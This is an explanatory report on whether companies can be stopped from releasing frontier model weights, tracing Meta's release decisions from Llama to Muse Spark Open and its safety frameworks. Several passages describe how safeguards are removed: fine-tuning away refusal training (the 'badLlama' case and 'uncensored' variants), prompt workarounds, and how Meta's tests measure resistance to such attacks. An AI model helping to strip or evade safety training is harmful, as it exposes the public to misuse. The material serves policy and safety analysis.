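# Can a company be stopped from releasing frontier model weights?

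## What releasing model weights means and who decides

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. They determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The weights and the architecture (the layout of the calculations that use them) together make up the working model. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the model, run it and change it. On 15 October 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion of them. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists four services that offer the files for download, including Hugging Face, a widely used public site for sharing AI models.

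For this release, Meta cites its own safety test, which found that the model met the thresholds in the company's framework. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, says that release decisions in general rest solely on the developer's judgment, with no shared standard to guide them. "Solely" may be a little too strong, since laws, courts and customers all have some influence over a company. In this report, a lever is anything that could stop, delay or reshape a release. Levers matter most for frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Muse Spark Open arguably falls just short of that. Meta has a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it wants to keep to itself, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

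### Open weights, open source and licences

Many leading models are closed. People use them through a website or an API (which lets one program send requests to another), and the weights stay on servers that the developer or a partner controls. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, usually under a licence and without the training data.

Companies often call models with released weights "open source", but that label is mostly wrong by the software industry's own definition. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) compared the licence of Llama 3.2, an older Meta model, with the Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition. The licence met the requirement for free redistribution, but it broke other clauses by excluding companies with more than 700 million monthly users, forbidding certain uses, and changing its terms once somebody built the model into a product.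 Meta could have fixed these problems by redrafting the licence, but the model would still have fallen short because Meta kept the training data private, and nobody outside the company can train the model afresh without it. Some projects do publish everything. AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* gives the example of OLMo, which the research institute AI2 released with its data, training code and evaluation methods.

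Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, typically on a much smaller set of new examples, so that its weights shift a little. Anyone who holds the weights can do it. Nobel and colleagues stress that an outsider can teach a general model to write lyrics like Stephen Sondheim's, but could not have used Llama 2 to build a rival to Llama 3. These limits constrain competitors but do little to prevent misuse, because a small shift in the weights is enough to remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Nobel and colleagues put the cost of removing it at under $200, and Özcan and colleagues report thousands of "uncensored" variants on Hugging Face. The $200 figure dates from 2024 and from smaller models, so fine-tuning something the size of Muse Spark Open must cost a good deal more. But only one person has to pay for it, because everyone else can download the result.

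Closed models have a milder form of the same weakness. Users get around their refusals with cleverly worded prompts, and some developers sell fine-tuning through the API. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that reported on open weights in 2024, names this fine-tuning as another way around the safeguards. But when fine-tuning runs through the API, the developer can restrict the training examples and close the user's account.

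Distillation, by contrast, trains a new model on the outputs of an older one, so it requires the older model's answers but not its weights. Meta's Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model from August 2026 ("parameter" is for most purposes another word for weight), was distilled from the larger Muse (Hugging Face, 2026). Developers that keep their weights private therefore still have reason to fear imitation. Distillation also means that a published model can be used to train new models that contain none of its files.

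Muse Glimmer carries the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard text that lets people use, change and sell a model nearly as they like. Muse Spark Open has Meta's own licence. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that a business with more than $20 million in gross revenue over the past twelve months must sign a separate agreement before it sells access to the model; smaller developers pay nothing. A term like that works on cloud companies, which can be identified and sued, but is much weaker against someone who misuses the model anonymously. Meta's licence did not stop one group from producing "badLlama", a version of Llama without its safeguards, which Nobel and colleagues think plausibly violated the licence.

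### Why a release cannot be undone

The files are small enough to keep. A weight takes up as much room as the precision at which one stores it, so at 8 bits (one byte) per weight the sum for Muse Spark Open is

816 × 10⁹ weights × 1 byte = 816 GB,

and at 4 bits, half a byte, it is 408 GB. Engineers call this kind of rounding quantisation, and it costs some accuracy.

Real files run larger than the sum. A Hugging Face user, dudeman2512, in *Muse-Glimmer-30B-FP8*, published converted copies of Muse Glimmer that take 34.4 GB at 8 bits and 23.4 GB at 4 bits, where simple multiplication gives 30 and 15, presumably because some of the numbers stay at higher precision. If Muse Spark Open swelled in the same proportion, it would come to about 940 GB or 640 GB. Either fits on an ordinary 2-terabyte external drive. Over a gigabit connection, 816 GB takes a little under two hours to download. (The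 converted Glimmer is also a fair picture of what happens to published weights: somebody Meta has presumably never heard of now distributes Meta's model in a new format.)

Running the model is harder than storing it. Muse Spark Open uses only 42 billion of its 816 billion weights for each token (a word or piece of a word), but different tokens use different weights, so the machine has to keep all of them in memory it can access quickly. Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026) reports that the model needs 1 TB of memory and that a set of four Apple Mac Studios to run it costs roughly $38,000. Most hobbyists can't afford that, but a mid-sized firm or a well-funded criminal group easily could, and either could rent the hardware instead.

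If Meta changed its mind about a release, it could ask Hugging Face and the other sites to delete the files, and they might well comply. People who already had the files could still pass them on, as the NTIA points out, and the French developer Mistral AI first released its Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. A takedown can still reduce the number of users. GitHub, the code-sharing platform, told the NTIA that anything posted online is obscure by default and that wide availability depends on platforms. People who run very large models also tend to use commercial data centres, which authorities can find. But nobody can eliminate every copy or confirm that none remain.

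The developer of a closed model can monitor what users ask, refuse customers, update the model and shut it down. According to AI Central, when Anthropic retired two Claude models from its API, every application built on them had to migrate or break. Meta can do none of this to a copy of its model on somebody else's machine. It can publish a safer version, but people are free to ignore it. Companies that host the model for paying customers can still do some monitoring, but a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA warns that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" when others hold the weights (described in Help Net Security, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026). *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and Bommasani, 2024) lists poor monitoring among the distinctive properties of open models that lead to both benefits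 and risks. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep its patients' data away from the developer, but the same privacy prevents the developer from seeing what a criminal does with the model.

Meta argued in its 2024 submission to the NTIA that closed models create "an illusion of security", since thieves can steal the weights and careless staff can leak them. Both can happen, and a stolen model is as hard to recall as a published one. But a company can guard against theft, while it is certain to lose control of the weights if it releases them.

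### Before, at and after release

| Moment | Levers | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | A legal ban; a duty to obtain a government licence; a compulsory safety test; a veto inside the company | Whether public copies exist at all |
| At release | The terms of the model's licence; staged access | Who receives copies first, and on what terms |
| After release | Limits on hosting; fines; damages | How easily new users find and run the model, and what the release costs the developer |

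Staged access means that a developer gives a few people access to a model before everyone else, to leave time for problems to appear. Meta did this with Audiobox, an audio model that could help people imitate voices. It published a demonstration and a research paper, but gave only a small group of researchers access to the model itself. The developer can still decide later whether to release the model more widely, as long as no recipient leaks the files.

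Most of the power is in the top row, because before release a regulator or an executive has to control only one company with one set of files. A day after release, the regulator would have to control everyone who might have a copy, in every country. The NTIA also concluded that any restriction on open weights will work best on models that have not yet been widely released. Fines and damages can be very large, but they don't retrieve released weights. They can prevent a release only if the company foresees them and decides not to publish.

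The NTIA observed that most research on what these models can do uses models that have already been released, so evidence that a restriction was justified may arrive only after the restriction can no longer help. Meta, for example, released its weights with a model card, a document that gives test results, and promised the full evaluation report later. Outsiders will be able to dispute that report only after people have downloaded the weights.

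### Marginal risk

Much of the argument over whether a release is acceptable is about what to compare it with. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. The NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, was greater than the risk from less powerful AI and other technologies (such as search engines), and added to the risk from weights already published.

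Whether a model can be released can depend on whether the regulator tests its marginal or its absolute risk. In a hypothetical case, 100 people attempt a dangerous task, and 2 would succeed with a search engine, 10 with the best open-weight model already available, and 11 with a new model that a company wants to publish. One regulator applies a marginal test that allows up to 2 more successes than existing open models do. The new model adds 1, so it passes. Another regulator applies an absolute test, under which no published model may let more than 5 in 100 people succeed. The same model fails because 11 is more than double the limit.

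Both regulators have reasonable positions. Blocking the new model would leave the old one in circulation, so it would prevent perhaps one success in a hundred and lose whatever good the new model would have done. But if nine more companies follow, each with a model that raises the success rate by another point, every model passes the marginal test and 20 people in 100 eventually succeed. The result also depends on the baseline. Measured against the search engine alone, even the first of these models adds 9 points and fails both tests. The NTIA favoured marginal analysis but warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. The claim that somebody else will publish an equivalent model anyway is also marginal reasoning, but it compares the new model with one that is forecast rather than one that already exists.

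Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, it fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks and concluded that the result was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. Özcan and colleagues say this comparison looks sensible but relies on a baseline that keeps changing. They note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without comparable evaluations. Those models then become part of the baseline for the next developer.

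*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a Columbia University meeting, sets out six steps that Kapoor and Bommasani proposed for making this comparison: specify the threat, establish the existing risk, establish the existing defences, show what risk the release adds, assess how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and state the uncertainties. They found that much earlier work had covered only some of these steps, which helps to explain why researchers disagreed, and that the evidence on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons was too thin to settle the size of the marginal risk. Those findings date from March 2024 and concern far weaker models, so they should not reassure anyone about the models of 2026. NTIA (2024) recommended in July of that year that the US government monitor open models without mandating restrictions, though Benton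 Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* lists restrictions on access among the steps that the agency kept in reserve.

### Can, should and would

Whether a release can be prevented depends on power and law. People who agree on the facts still disagree about whether it should be prevented, because they weigh the harms and benefits differently. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* accepts that nobody can recall weights or add guardrails later, but still supports open release because open models free countries and small firms from dependence on a single supplier. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* stays neutral, describing open-weight models as both the only AI that can truly belong to its user and a tool that anyone in the world can retrain to hack.

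Banning models already in circulation is easily confused with stopping a company from releasing one. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* argues that governments should police conduct, not code. To support this, it asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American firm running one on its own servers, or to a version that a start-up had improved. These are good objections to banning models already in circulation, but they are much weaker against an order forbidding one American company from publishing a model it still holds.

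A company may keep a frontier model closed by choice, so a closed model does not show that anyone prevented its release. That choice can also change without any change in the law. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes American open releases as voluntary and one-off, and says that the leading labs keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. Meta told the NTIA in 2024 that publishing a costly model might not make business sense "at first, or even at all". The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reported that the original Muse Spark came out closed. In October 2026, Alexandr Wang, speaking for Meta, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology for reasons of security and performance.

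## Meta's changes of course, from Llama to Muse Spark Open

Meta only recently began keeping its best model private. From Llama 2 in 2023 to Llama 4 in 2025, it published the weights of the strongest language models it had finished, and its executives defended this as a principle. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark but kept the weights private. Six months later it published the weights of a newer version of Muse Spark and kept a stronger model private. As far as anyone has reported, no regulator or court ordered any of these changes, so they are good evidence of what motivates Meta when the law leaves the choice to it.

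### The leak and Llama 2

Meta announced the first LLaMA in February 2023, in sizes of up to 65 billion weights. It offered the files only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence, saying this would let academics study large models while limiting misuse. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, including one to GitHub about a tool that helped people download the files, but it could not retrieve the copies. Two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to complain.

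On 18 July 2023, Meta offered Llama 2 free for commercial use as well as research, rather than tightening access in response to the leak. Zuckerberg said this was because open source lets many more developers build with new technology. Industry analysts quoted in Robison (2023), *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, gave more commercial explanations. Andrew Cornwall of the research firm Forrester thought Meta wanted to become the default provider, and that a capable free model would make it harder for Google or OpenAI to compete on price. He added that developers would no longer need "to hunt down illicit models", presumably meaning the leaked ones. The leak had also made a public release a smaller step, since Meta had already lost control of the previous generation.

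The licence terms support the analysts. Any company with more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the release had to ask Meta for a licence, so a start-up that passed that number later was unaffected. The clause seems to have been aimed at a few existing giants, and Robison names Snapchat, TikTok and WeChat as likely targets. A second clause barred people from using Llama 2 to improve other large language models. According to IntuitionLabs, the 700-million threshold was still in the licence for Llama 4.

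In The Verge's *Meta's AI research head wants open source licensing to change* (2023), Joelle Pineau, who then ran Meta's fundamental AI research group, described the limits as a balance between the benefits of sharing information and the potential costs to Meta's business. She also said that Meta releases research to a smaller group when it doesn't know what harm the research could do. Meta was therefore citing both commercial and safety reasons for limiting releases three years before it closed a flagship model.

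### Why an advertising company gives models away

Meta made its fullest case for openness in July 2024, when it published Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion weights. In an essay released the same day, Zuckerberg called open-source AI the "world's best shot" at using the technology for everyone's prosperity and security, a line that Intelligibberish's *Meta Spent Years Championing Open-Source AI. Muse Spark Kills That Story* later quoted against him. He also argued that openness made business sense for Meta. The company makes nearly all its money from advertising and did not sell access to models as OpenAI did, so giving Llama away cost it no sales. Zuckerberg recalled how Apple's rules had constrained Meta's apps on the iPhone, and he did not want to depend on another company's platform again. If thousands of outside developers built tools around Llama, Meta would get better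 tools and cheaper computing for its own products.

As a rough sum, publishing pays when

cheaper tools + wider use + pressure on rivals' prices > lost sales of access + help to competitors.

In 2024, Meta lost almost no sales by releasing weights, and it was behind OpenAI, so it had few secrets that the leaders needed. Either of those facts could change. Rising training costs affect the decision to release weights only indirectly, because Meta pays for the training whether or not it publishes the result. As the bill grows, investors want to see revenue from the model itself, and selling access is the obvious way to get some.

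### Llama 4 and the first warnings

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, again publishing the weights of the two models it had finished. The reception was poor. According to Fortune (2026), Meta later admitted that it had reported benchmark scores from specialised, unreleased versions of the model. The version that people could download did worse. In *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Bosworth explains that Meta had put all its promising ideas into Llama 3 and "unwittingly killed the pipeline", which left Llama 4 behind on reasoning and several other techniques.

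Meta had also previewed Behemoth, a far larger Llama 4 model with nearly 2 trillion weights, while it was still in training. In May 2025 the press, citing unnamed sources, reported that Meta had postponed its release because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. If those reports are right, Meta kept Behemoth private because the model disappointed the people who made it, not because of outside pressure.

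Zuckerberg then rebuilt the AI operation. He hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, as part of a deal worth about $15 billion, and put him in charge of a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 30 July 2025, in an essay on "personal superintelligence", Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of new safety concerns. He told investors the same day that his thinking hadn't particularly changed, since Meta had never published everything. But Zuckerberg, who makes the decision, also gave a second reason for caution, which is the right-hand side of the sum above: some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to run, so sharing them might mainly help competitors.

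### The closed Muse Spark

On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's group, and kept the weights private. The company promised almost at once that open releases would continue. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) quotes a post in which Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include "new open source models". Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported a plan to release a version of Muse Spark itself under an open licence.

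Shortly before the launch, Axios' *Scoop* had reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta would eventually open versions of its new models, but first wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and check that the open versions added no new level of safety risk. Wang had indicated that some of the largest models would stay closed. In a passage labeled as interpretation, Axios called the approach a hedge, open enough to win over developers but closed where the biggest models gave Meta a competitive edge.

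Wang gave his own explanation on 4 June, at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco. During development, Muse Spark had set off internal alerts, including some about biological risks. He said Meta has many ways to reduce such risks when it runs a model inside its own product, but "It's much harder to do that when you open-source the model" (Observer, *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’*, 2026). Financial Express' *Alexandr Wang says Meta will offer AI health to get an edge* reports that the biological findings led directly to the decision to keep the model closed. The words Observer quotes don't quite establish that, because they show that safety counted against an open release, but not that Meta would have published Muse Spark without the alerts.

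Still, there are reasons to take Wang's account seriously. The unnamed sources had mentioned a safety check in April, so he did not invent the concern two months later to excuse an unpopular decision. He also said at the same conference that Muse Spark was "not at the tier of the leading frontier models", which weakens the theory that Meta was keeping secrets from OpenAI and Anthropic.

But Meta's finances had changed a great deal since 2024. Observer puts Meta's expected capital spending for 2026 at $125 billion to $145 billion, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. These figures cover data centres and equipment for the whole company, including its advertising systems, not just Muse Spark. In *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), an interview with Zuckerberg and Wang, Zuckerberg recalled that at the end of 2025 he was preparing to spend $100 billion or $200 billion before anyone had seen the models.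 At the time of the launch, The Decoder commented that this spending would eventually have to start paying for itself.

By July, Meta was selling access. *Meta Sparks A Price War* lists what it charged for Muse Spark 1.1 through its API, at first only to Americans on a waiting list: $1.25 per million tokens of input and $4.25 per million tokens of output, with a discount for repeated input. A business that sends 10 billion new tokens a month and gets 2 billion back would pay

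10,000 × $1.25 + 2,000 × $4.25 = $12,500 + $8,500 = $21,000 a month.

If Meta published the weights of a model it was selling on those terms, the same business could buy the same answers from any cloud company with enough hardware. That company could charge less because it would have no training costs to recover. In 2024 Meta had no such customers, so releasing weights did not carry this risk.

### The August 2026 essay

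Four months after closing Muse Spark, Meta changed direction again. On 10 August 2026 it published Muse Glimmer, a small model distilled from Muse Spark, and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. On the same day, Zuckerberg published "The Future is for Everyone", an essay of about 6,500 words.

His main argument was that advanced AI should be widely distributed, because if a few people, companies or governments control superintelligence, the results will be worse for everyone else. He wrote that Meta builds for individuals, while "most other labs" build for companies and governments. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, reports that he also opposed restricting Americans' access to foreign open models. He preferred to make American ones the best in the world by removing the hurdles their developers face.

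One of those hurdles, in his view, was hostility to distillation. The Trump administration had promised to crack down on Chinese companies that distil American models, and Anthropic had accused DeepSeek of doing so. Zuckerberg replied that "you can learn from anything you can observe" and that the United States could not lead if it restricted itself on this point (quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026). People do learn this way, and so do companies that study a rival's product. Opponents object that distillation lets a competitor get much of the benefit of an expensive model for the price of some API calls, which weakens the incentive to train one. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation.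 Each side's position suits its own interests, since Meta is trying to catch up with companies that are in the lead. Zuckerberg's position also fits poorly with Meta's earlier policy, since the Llama 2 licence had banned people from using the model to improve other models.

The outside pressure in August came mostly from the market. Chinese developers led in open-weight models, and Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) described growing interest in such models among businesses worried about AI costs. Meta's shares had fallen about 10% since January. Nolan thought Meta might be trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short, and that openness would give it a political argument for seeking support from users and the government. This is also a reporter's interpretation, but the essay does include a request for Washington's help.

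Releasing Muse Glimmer under the Apache licence was also a concession that cost Meta little money. The model runs on a personal computer with a single graphics card, so few people would have paid anyone to host it. Amanda Brock, who heads the industry group OpenUK, praised the licence as free of any commercial restrictions, unlike Llama's (Saini (2026), in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*).

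### Muse Spark Open

Ars Technica had reported in August that the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 would follow within a few weeks, but they took a little over nine. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on or shortly before 2 September and would not say whether it would open that model, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. It then launched the stronger Muse Wonder, also closed, a few days before it released Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Meta had promised to publish its best model, but Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer its best by the time the weights came out.

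Meta trained the open version further for safety before publishing it, because a downloaded copy comes without the filters that Meta can run in its own service. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by Meta engineers who work on the PyTorch programming tools, the extra training is meant to make the model "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails". The model card still recommends that people add their own guardrails.

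Some observers suspected that this training had damaged the model, because it scored below Muse Spark 1.3. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, offers a simpler explanation. The open model is probably version 1.2 with safety training added, which would have lowered its score by only 1 point on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests. A drop that small would make the extra training an easy decision for Meta. It is much less clear how long the training will protect anyone, because fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, and the same PyTorch team published tools for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open on the day of the release. Meta says that its tests showed strong safeguards, but its announcement doesn't say whether those tests included attempts to train the safeguards away. The full evaluation report might say, but Meta had not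 yet published it when it released the weights.

Biological risk may have kept the first Muse Spark closed in April. Meta's public explanation for why a later version was acceptable in October is the safety training and the finding that the model met the thresholds in its safety framework. Competition may also have helped. Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which came out in July and August, so publishing it in October probably added less risk than it would have in April. The commercial cost was also lower by then because Meta had two better models to sell.

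### What the Muse licence restricts

The Muse Model License lets anyone fine-tune Muse Spark Open and use it for research or inside their own organisation. The restrictions fall mainly on companies that build products with it or sell access to it:

- A company that uses the model in a product must display the words "Built with Muse". Llama had a similar rule, and Lambert says almost nobody complies with such terms.
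- Users must accept a list of prohibited uses.
- Large firms need a separate agreement with Meta before they sell access to the model.
- The terms also cover the model's outputs and any new models made from it.

Published accounts disagree about how much revenue a firm must have before it needs Meta's permission. Financial Express reports a threshold of $20 million a year, including the revenue of affiliated companies. Lambert puts it at $20 million a month, which is twelve times as high. A hosting company with $100 million a year in revenue would need permission under the first account but not under the second. The first account is more detailed, so it is perhaps more likely to follow the licence's wording. Meta's threshold would also be easy to confuse with the one in the licence for Kimi K2, a Chinese model, which is $20 million in monthly revenue.

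Either way, the rule lets Meta recover some of what it gives up by publishing. Few people own hardware that can run Muse Spark Open, so most will rent access from a hosting company. Lambert says that other developers use similar clauses to make hosts share their revenue. The old Llama clause kept the model from a few giant rivals, while this one lets Meta charge the companies that resell it. The licence therefore gives Meta more reason to release the weights.

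The terms on outputs are harder to reconcile with the August essay. Lambert thinks it is legally unclear whether people can safely use text from Muse Spark Open to train other models, whereas Financial Express reports that the licence permits distilling smaller ones. If Meta does claim control over what others train on the model's outputs, it is restricting a practice that Zuckerberg defended two months earlier. No court has tested the licence. Lambert expects many users to ignore it and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

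### Commerce, safety or regulation

A commercial motive can explain almost any decision Meta made about releasing weights. On that account, Meta opened Llama to weaken its rivals, closed Muse Spark to earn money, and opened it again to win back developers. An explanation that fits every outcome isn't very useful, so it helps to look at which models Meta published and which it kept closed.

| Model | Meta's best finished model at the time? | Weights |
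|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, February 2023 | Yes | Researchers only, until the leak |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Yes | Public |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Yes | Public |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Yes | Public |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | Yes | Private |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | No | Public |
| Muse Spark 1.3, September 2026 | Yes | Private |
| Muse Wonder, October 2026 | Yes | Private |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | No | Public |

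Before 2026, Meta published its best model, but in 2026 it published only models it had already surpassed. The change came between April 2025 and April 2026, a year in which Llama 4 disappointed people, Wang took over, spending rose steeply, and Meta prepared to sell access to its models. Commercial motives are consistent with both the timing and the choice of older models, since publishing an older model gives up less revenue and reveals less to competitors.

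Safety concerns explain the pattern nearly as well, because a company's best model is usually also its most dangerous. They explain the timing less well, because Meta opened Llama 3.1 when it was close to the frontier but closed Muse Spark when it was behind. Safety could still account for the timing if a second-rate model in 2026 could do things that the best model of 2024 could not, as Wang's remark about biological alerts suggests. Public evidence can't separate the two motives, and both may well have favored the same decisions inside Meta.

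Regulation explains less of Meta's changes of course. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, within the crucial year. But TechCentral.ie points out that a model posing systemic risk has to meet all the requirements whatever its licence, so Meta would have gained little by keeping such a model closed. The same law was also in force when Meta started publishing weights again. In the United States, politics may have encouraged release, since Zuckerberg was asking for government help on the grounds that America needed strong open models.

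The on-the-record evidence that commerce mattered consists of Pineau's comments on the cost to the business, Zuckerberg's comments on helping competitors, and the licences. The details of the April plan to keep the largest models proprietary came from unnamed sources, but Wang confirmed the general policy in October, citing security and performance. Journalists inferred that Meta closed Muse Spark to make money from it, and no Meta executive says so in any of these interviews.

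Muse Wonder will be a better test. If Meta releases Wonder's weights soon after launching a stronger model, that will support the view that the company mainly protects its current best model. If the weights are still closed long after Meta and its competitors have released stronger models, commercial value will be a poor explanation, and Wang's concern about safety will look more like the main reason.

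## Company safety tests and control over the release decision

Meta has written rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. They apply while the company still holds the only copy of the weights, so they could stop a release more completely than any later measure. But Meta's own staff run the tests and can rewrite the rules. Whether the rules stop a release therefore depends largely on who makes the decision inside the company and whether anyone can overrule that person.

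### The 2025 framework

In May 2024, Meta and other developers signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. In line with those commitments, Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. The framework listed six catastrophic outcomes, three involving cybercrime and three involving chemical or biological weapons (Meta, 2025). For each outcome, it described at least one threat scenario in which attackers might bring it about. One scenario was an automated break-in at a large company with fully patched systems. In another, a small group without much training managed complex laboratory work. Meta included an outcome only if it was plausible, catastrophic, either immediate or beyond remedy, and "net new", meaning that nobody could already achieve it with existing tools.

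Meta then rated each model by its uplift, the extra help it gave someone trying to carry out a scenario. A model with no significant uplift was rated moderate, and Meta could release it. A model with significant uplift was rated high-risk, and Meta would not release it unless the company first reduced the risk to moderate. A model was rated critical if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk in the planned form of release. Meta would stop developing such a model.

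The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, objected that nobody could tell how to interpret "uniquely". Meta defined it to mean that the scenario would not occur without this particular model. Suppose two companies finish equally dangerous models a month apart and the first publishes its weights. On a literal reading, the definition counts only the risk the second model adds to the first, so the second can't be critical, however much damage it could do.

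The rules also let Meta change the criteria after seeing the results. If a model could carry out a threat scenario, Meta would look for other obstacles to an actual catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and test again, and the model's risk rating could drop from critical to high. This is scientifically reasonable, because a model that can do one step of an attack may be useless for the next, but it is less reassuring as a restraint on a company that has just spent heavily on the model. Meta also acknowledged that evaluation methods were too immature to measure uplift with definitive numbers, so senior staff would make the final judgment.

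### What changed in April 2026

Meta replaced the framework on 7 April 2026, the day before it launched its closed model Muse Spark. It described the new version as "more rigorous" and said it covered both open and closed releases. The main differences are in the change log and risk table of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
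| What makes a model high-risk | It gives significant uplift toward a threat scenario | Releasing it could substantially contribute to one |
| Response to a high rating | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| What makes a model critical | It would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Developing it further could substantially contribute to a scenario, or releasing it could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk |
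| Response to a critical rating | "Stop" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| Who decides | A leadership team | The chief AI officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, and cannot feasibly regain that ability. The Center for AI Policy also complained that the first version omitted loss of control.

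The responses are plainly softer. For a high-risk model the practical change may be small, since the old rules also told staff to bring the risk down to moderate, after which Meta could presumably release it. The change for critical models is bigger. Meta used to promise a halt until it found adequate safeguards. In the new risk table it promises to continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable. (Elsewhere in the same document it sets a firmer condition, that safeguards must first reduce the risk to moderate.)

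The triggers, however, are stricter. A model now "substantially contributes" if it is a material factor in an outcome, a much easier test to meet than being the only possible cause. Meta also changed the baseline for "net new", and now asks whether people could achieve the outcome with existing tools but without general-purpose AI. Under that test, a danger can still count as new even if capable Chinese open models already make it possible. But Meta's definition of an uplift study still gives the comparison group access to existing AI models, so the measured uplift will shrink as those models improve.

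The new version also covers more models. The 2025 glossary defined frontier AI as models that exceed the most advanced ones available, so a company behind its competitors could claim it had never built one. A model now qualifies if it is likely to be more capable than Meta's earlier models in one of the risk areas, or if Meta used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, runs the group that builds the models and supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk. Wang and the director together assign a model's rating, and Wang gives final approval for release. The two also confirm any change to the framework and receive employees' reports of violations, which also go to a separate internal compliance team. The board of directors has only general oversight of products and regulatory compliance. So if Wang wants to release a model that the director considers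 too dangerous, the framework gives the director no clear way to stop him. Some laws now require large developers to publish such frameworks, but Meta's gives no one outside the company a veto.

### How open release enters the tests

Meta first rates a model without its safeguards, then checks whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough for the planned type of release. For a closed model, it considers attackers who can only send prompts through the API, and for an open-weight model it also considers attackers who can train the model further. Meta says it will do some of that training itself, in the relevant dangerous subject, to estimate the most that others could get the model to do.

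The cybersecurity test shows how this works. Meta starts with simple capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a single, lightly defended target. It gives the model ten attempts at each and counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the success rate stays below 75% in every category, the model is at most moderate. That is a fairly cautious cut-off. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in ten is

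1 − (1 − p)¹⁰,

which reaches 75% when p is about 0.13. A model that fails six times out of seven can therefore still trigger the next stage. Meta provisionally rates it high and holds back the release until it has tested the model on realistic attacks. To be rated high after that, the model must do something like get through a simulated corporate network without setting off any alarms. Open weights make the threshold easier to reach, because Meta has to count what the model can do after fine-tuning.

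For chemical and biological risks, Meta gives an example standard for a model already rated above moderate. The model should refuse or respond safely to at least 80% of the requests on a test called BioTIER, and to at least 40% when the tester uses typical methods to get around refusals. Meta says it may demand more where a model's capabilities or the form of release increase the risk. Fortune reported that the first Muse Spark refused 98% of the time on one benchmark related to biological weapons, so it seems to have far exceeded the minimum, at least without an attack.

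But a refusal rate is weak evidence of how safe a model will be once its weights are published. Suppose a model is rated high for biological risk. If Meta keeps it closed, refusals, filters and account bans might together reduce the risk to moderate, and the rules would then allow a release. If Meta publishes the weights, an attacker can leave out the filters and train away the refusals, so the risk returns to high. If applied strictly, the April rules still forbid the open release of any high-risk model, despite the softer label, unless its safeguards work even after fine-tuning.

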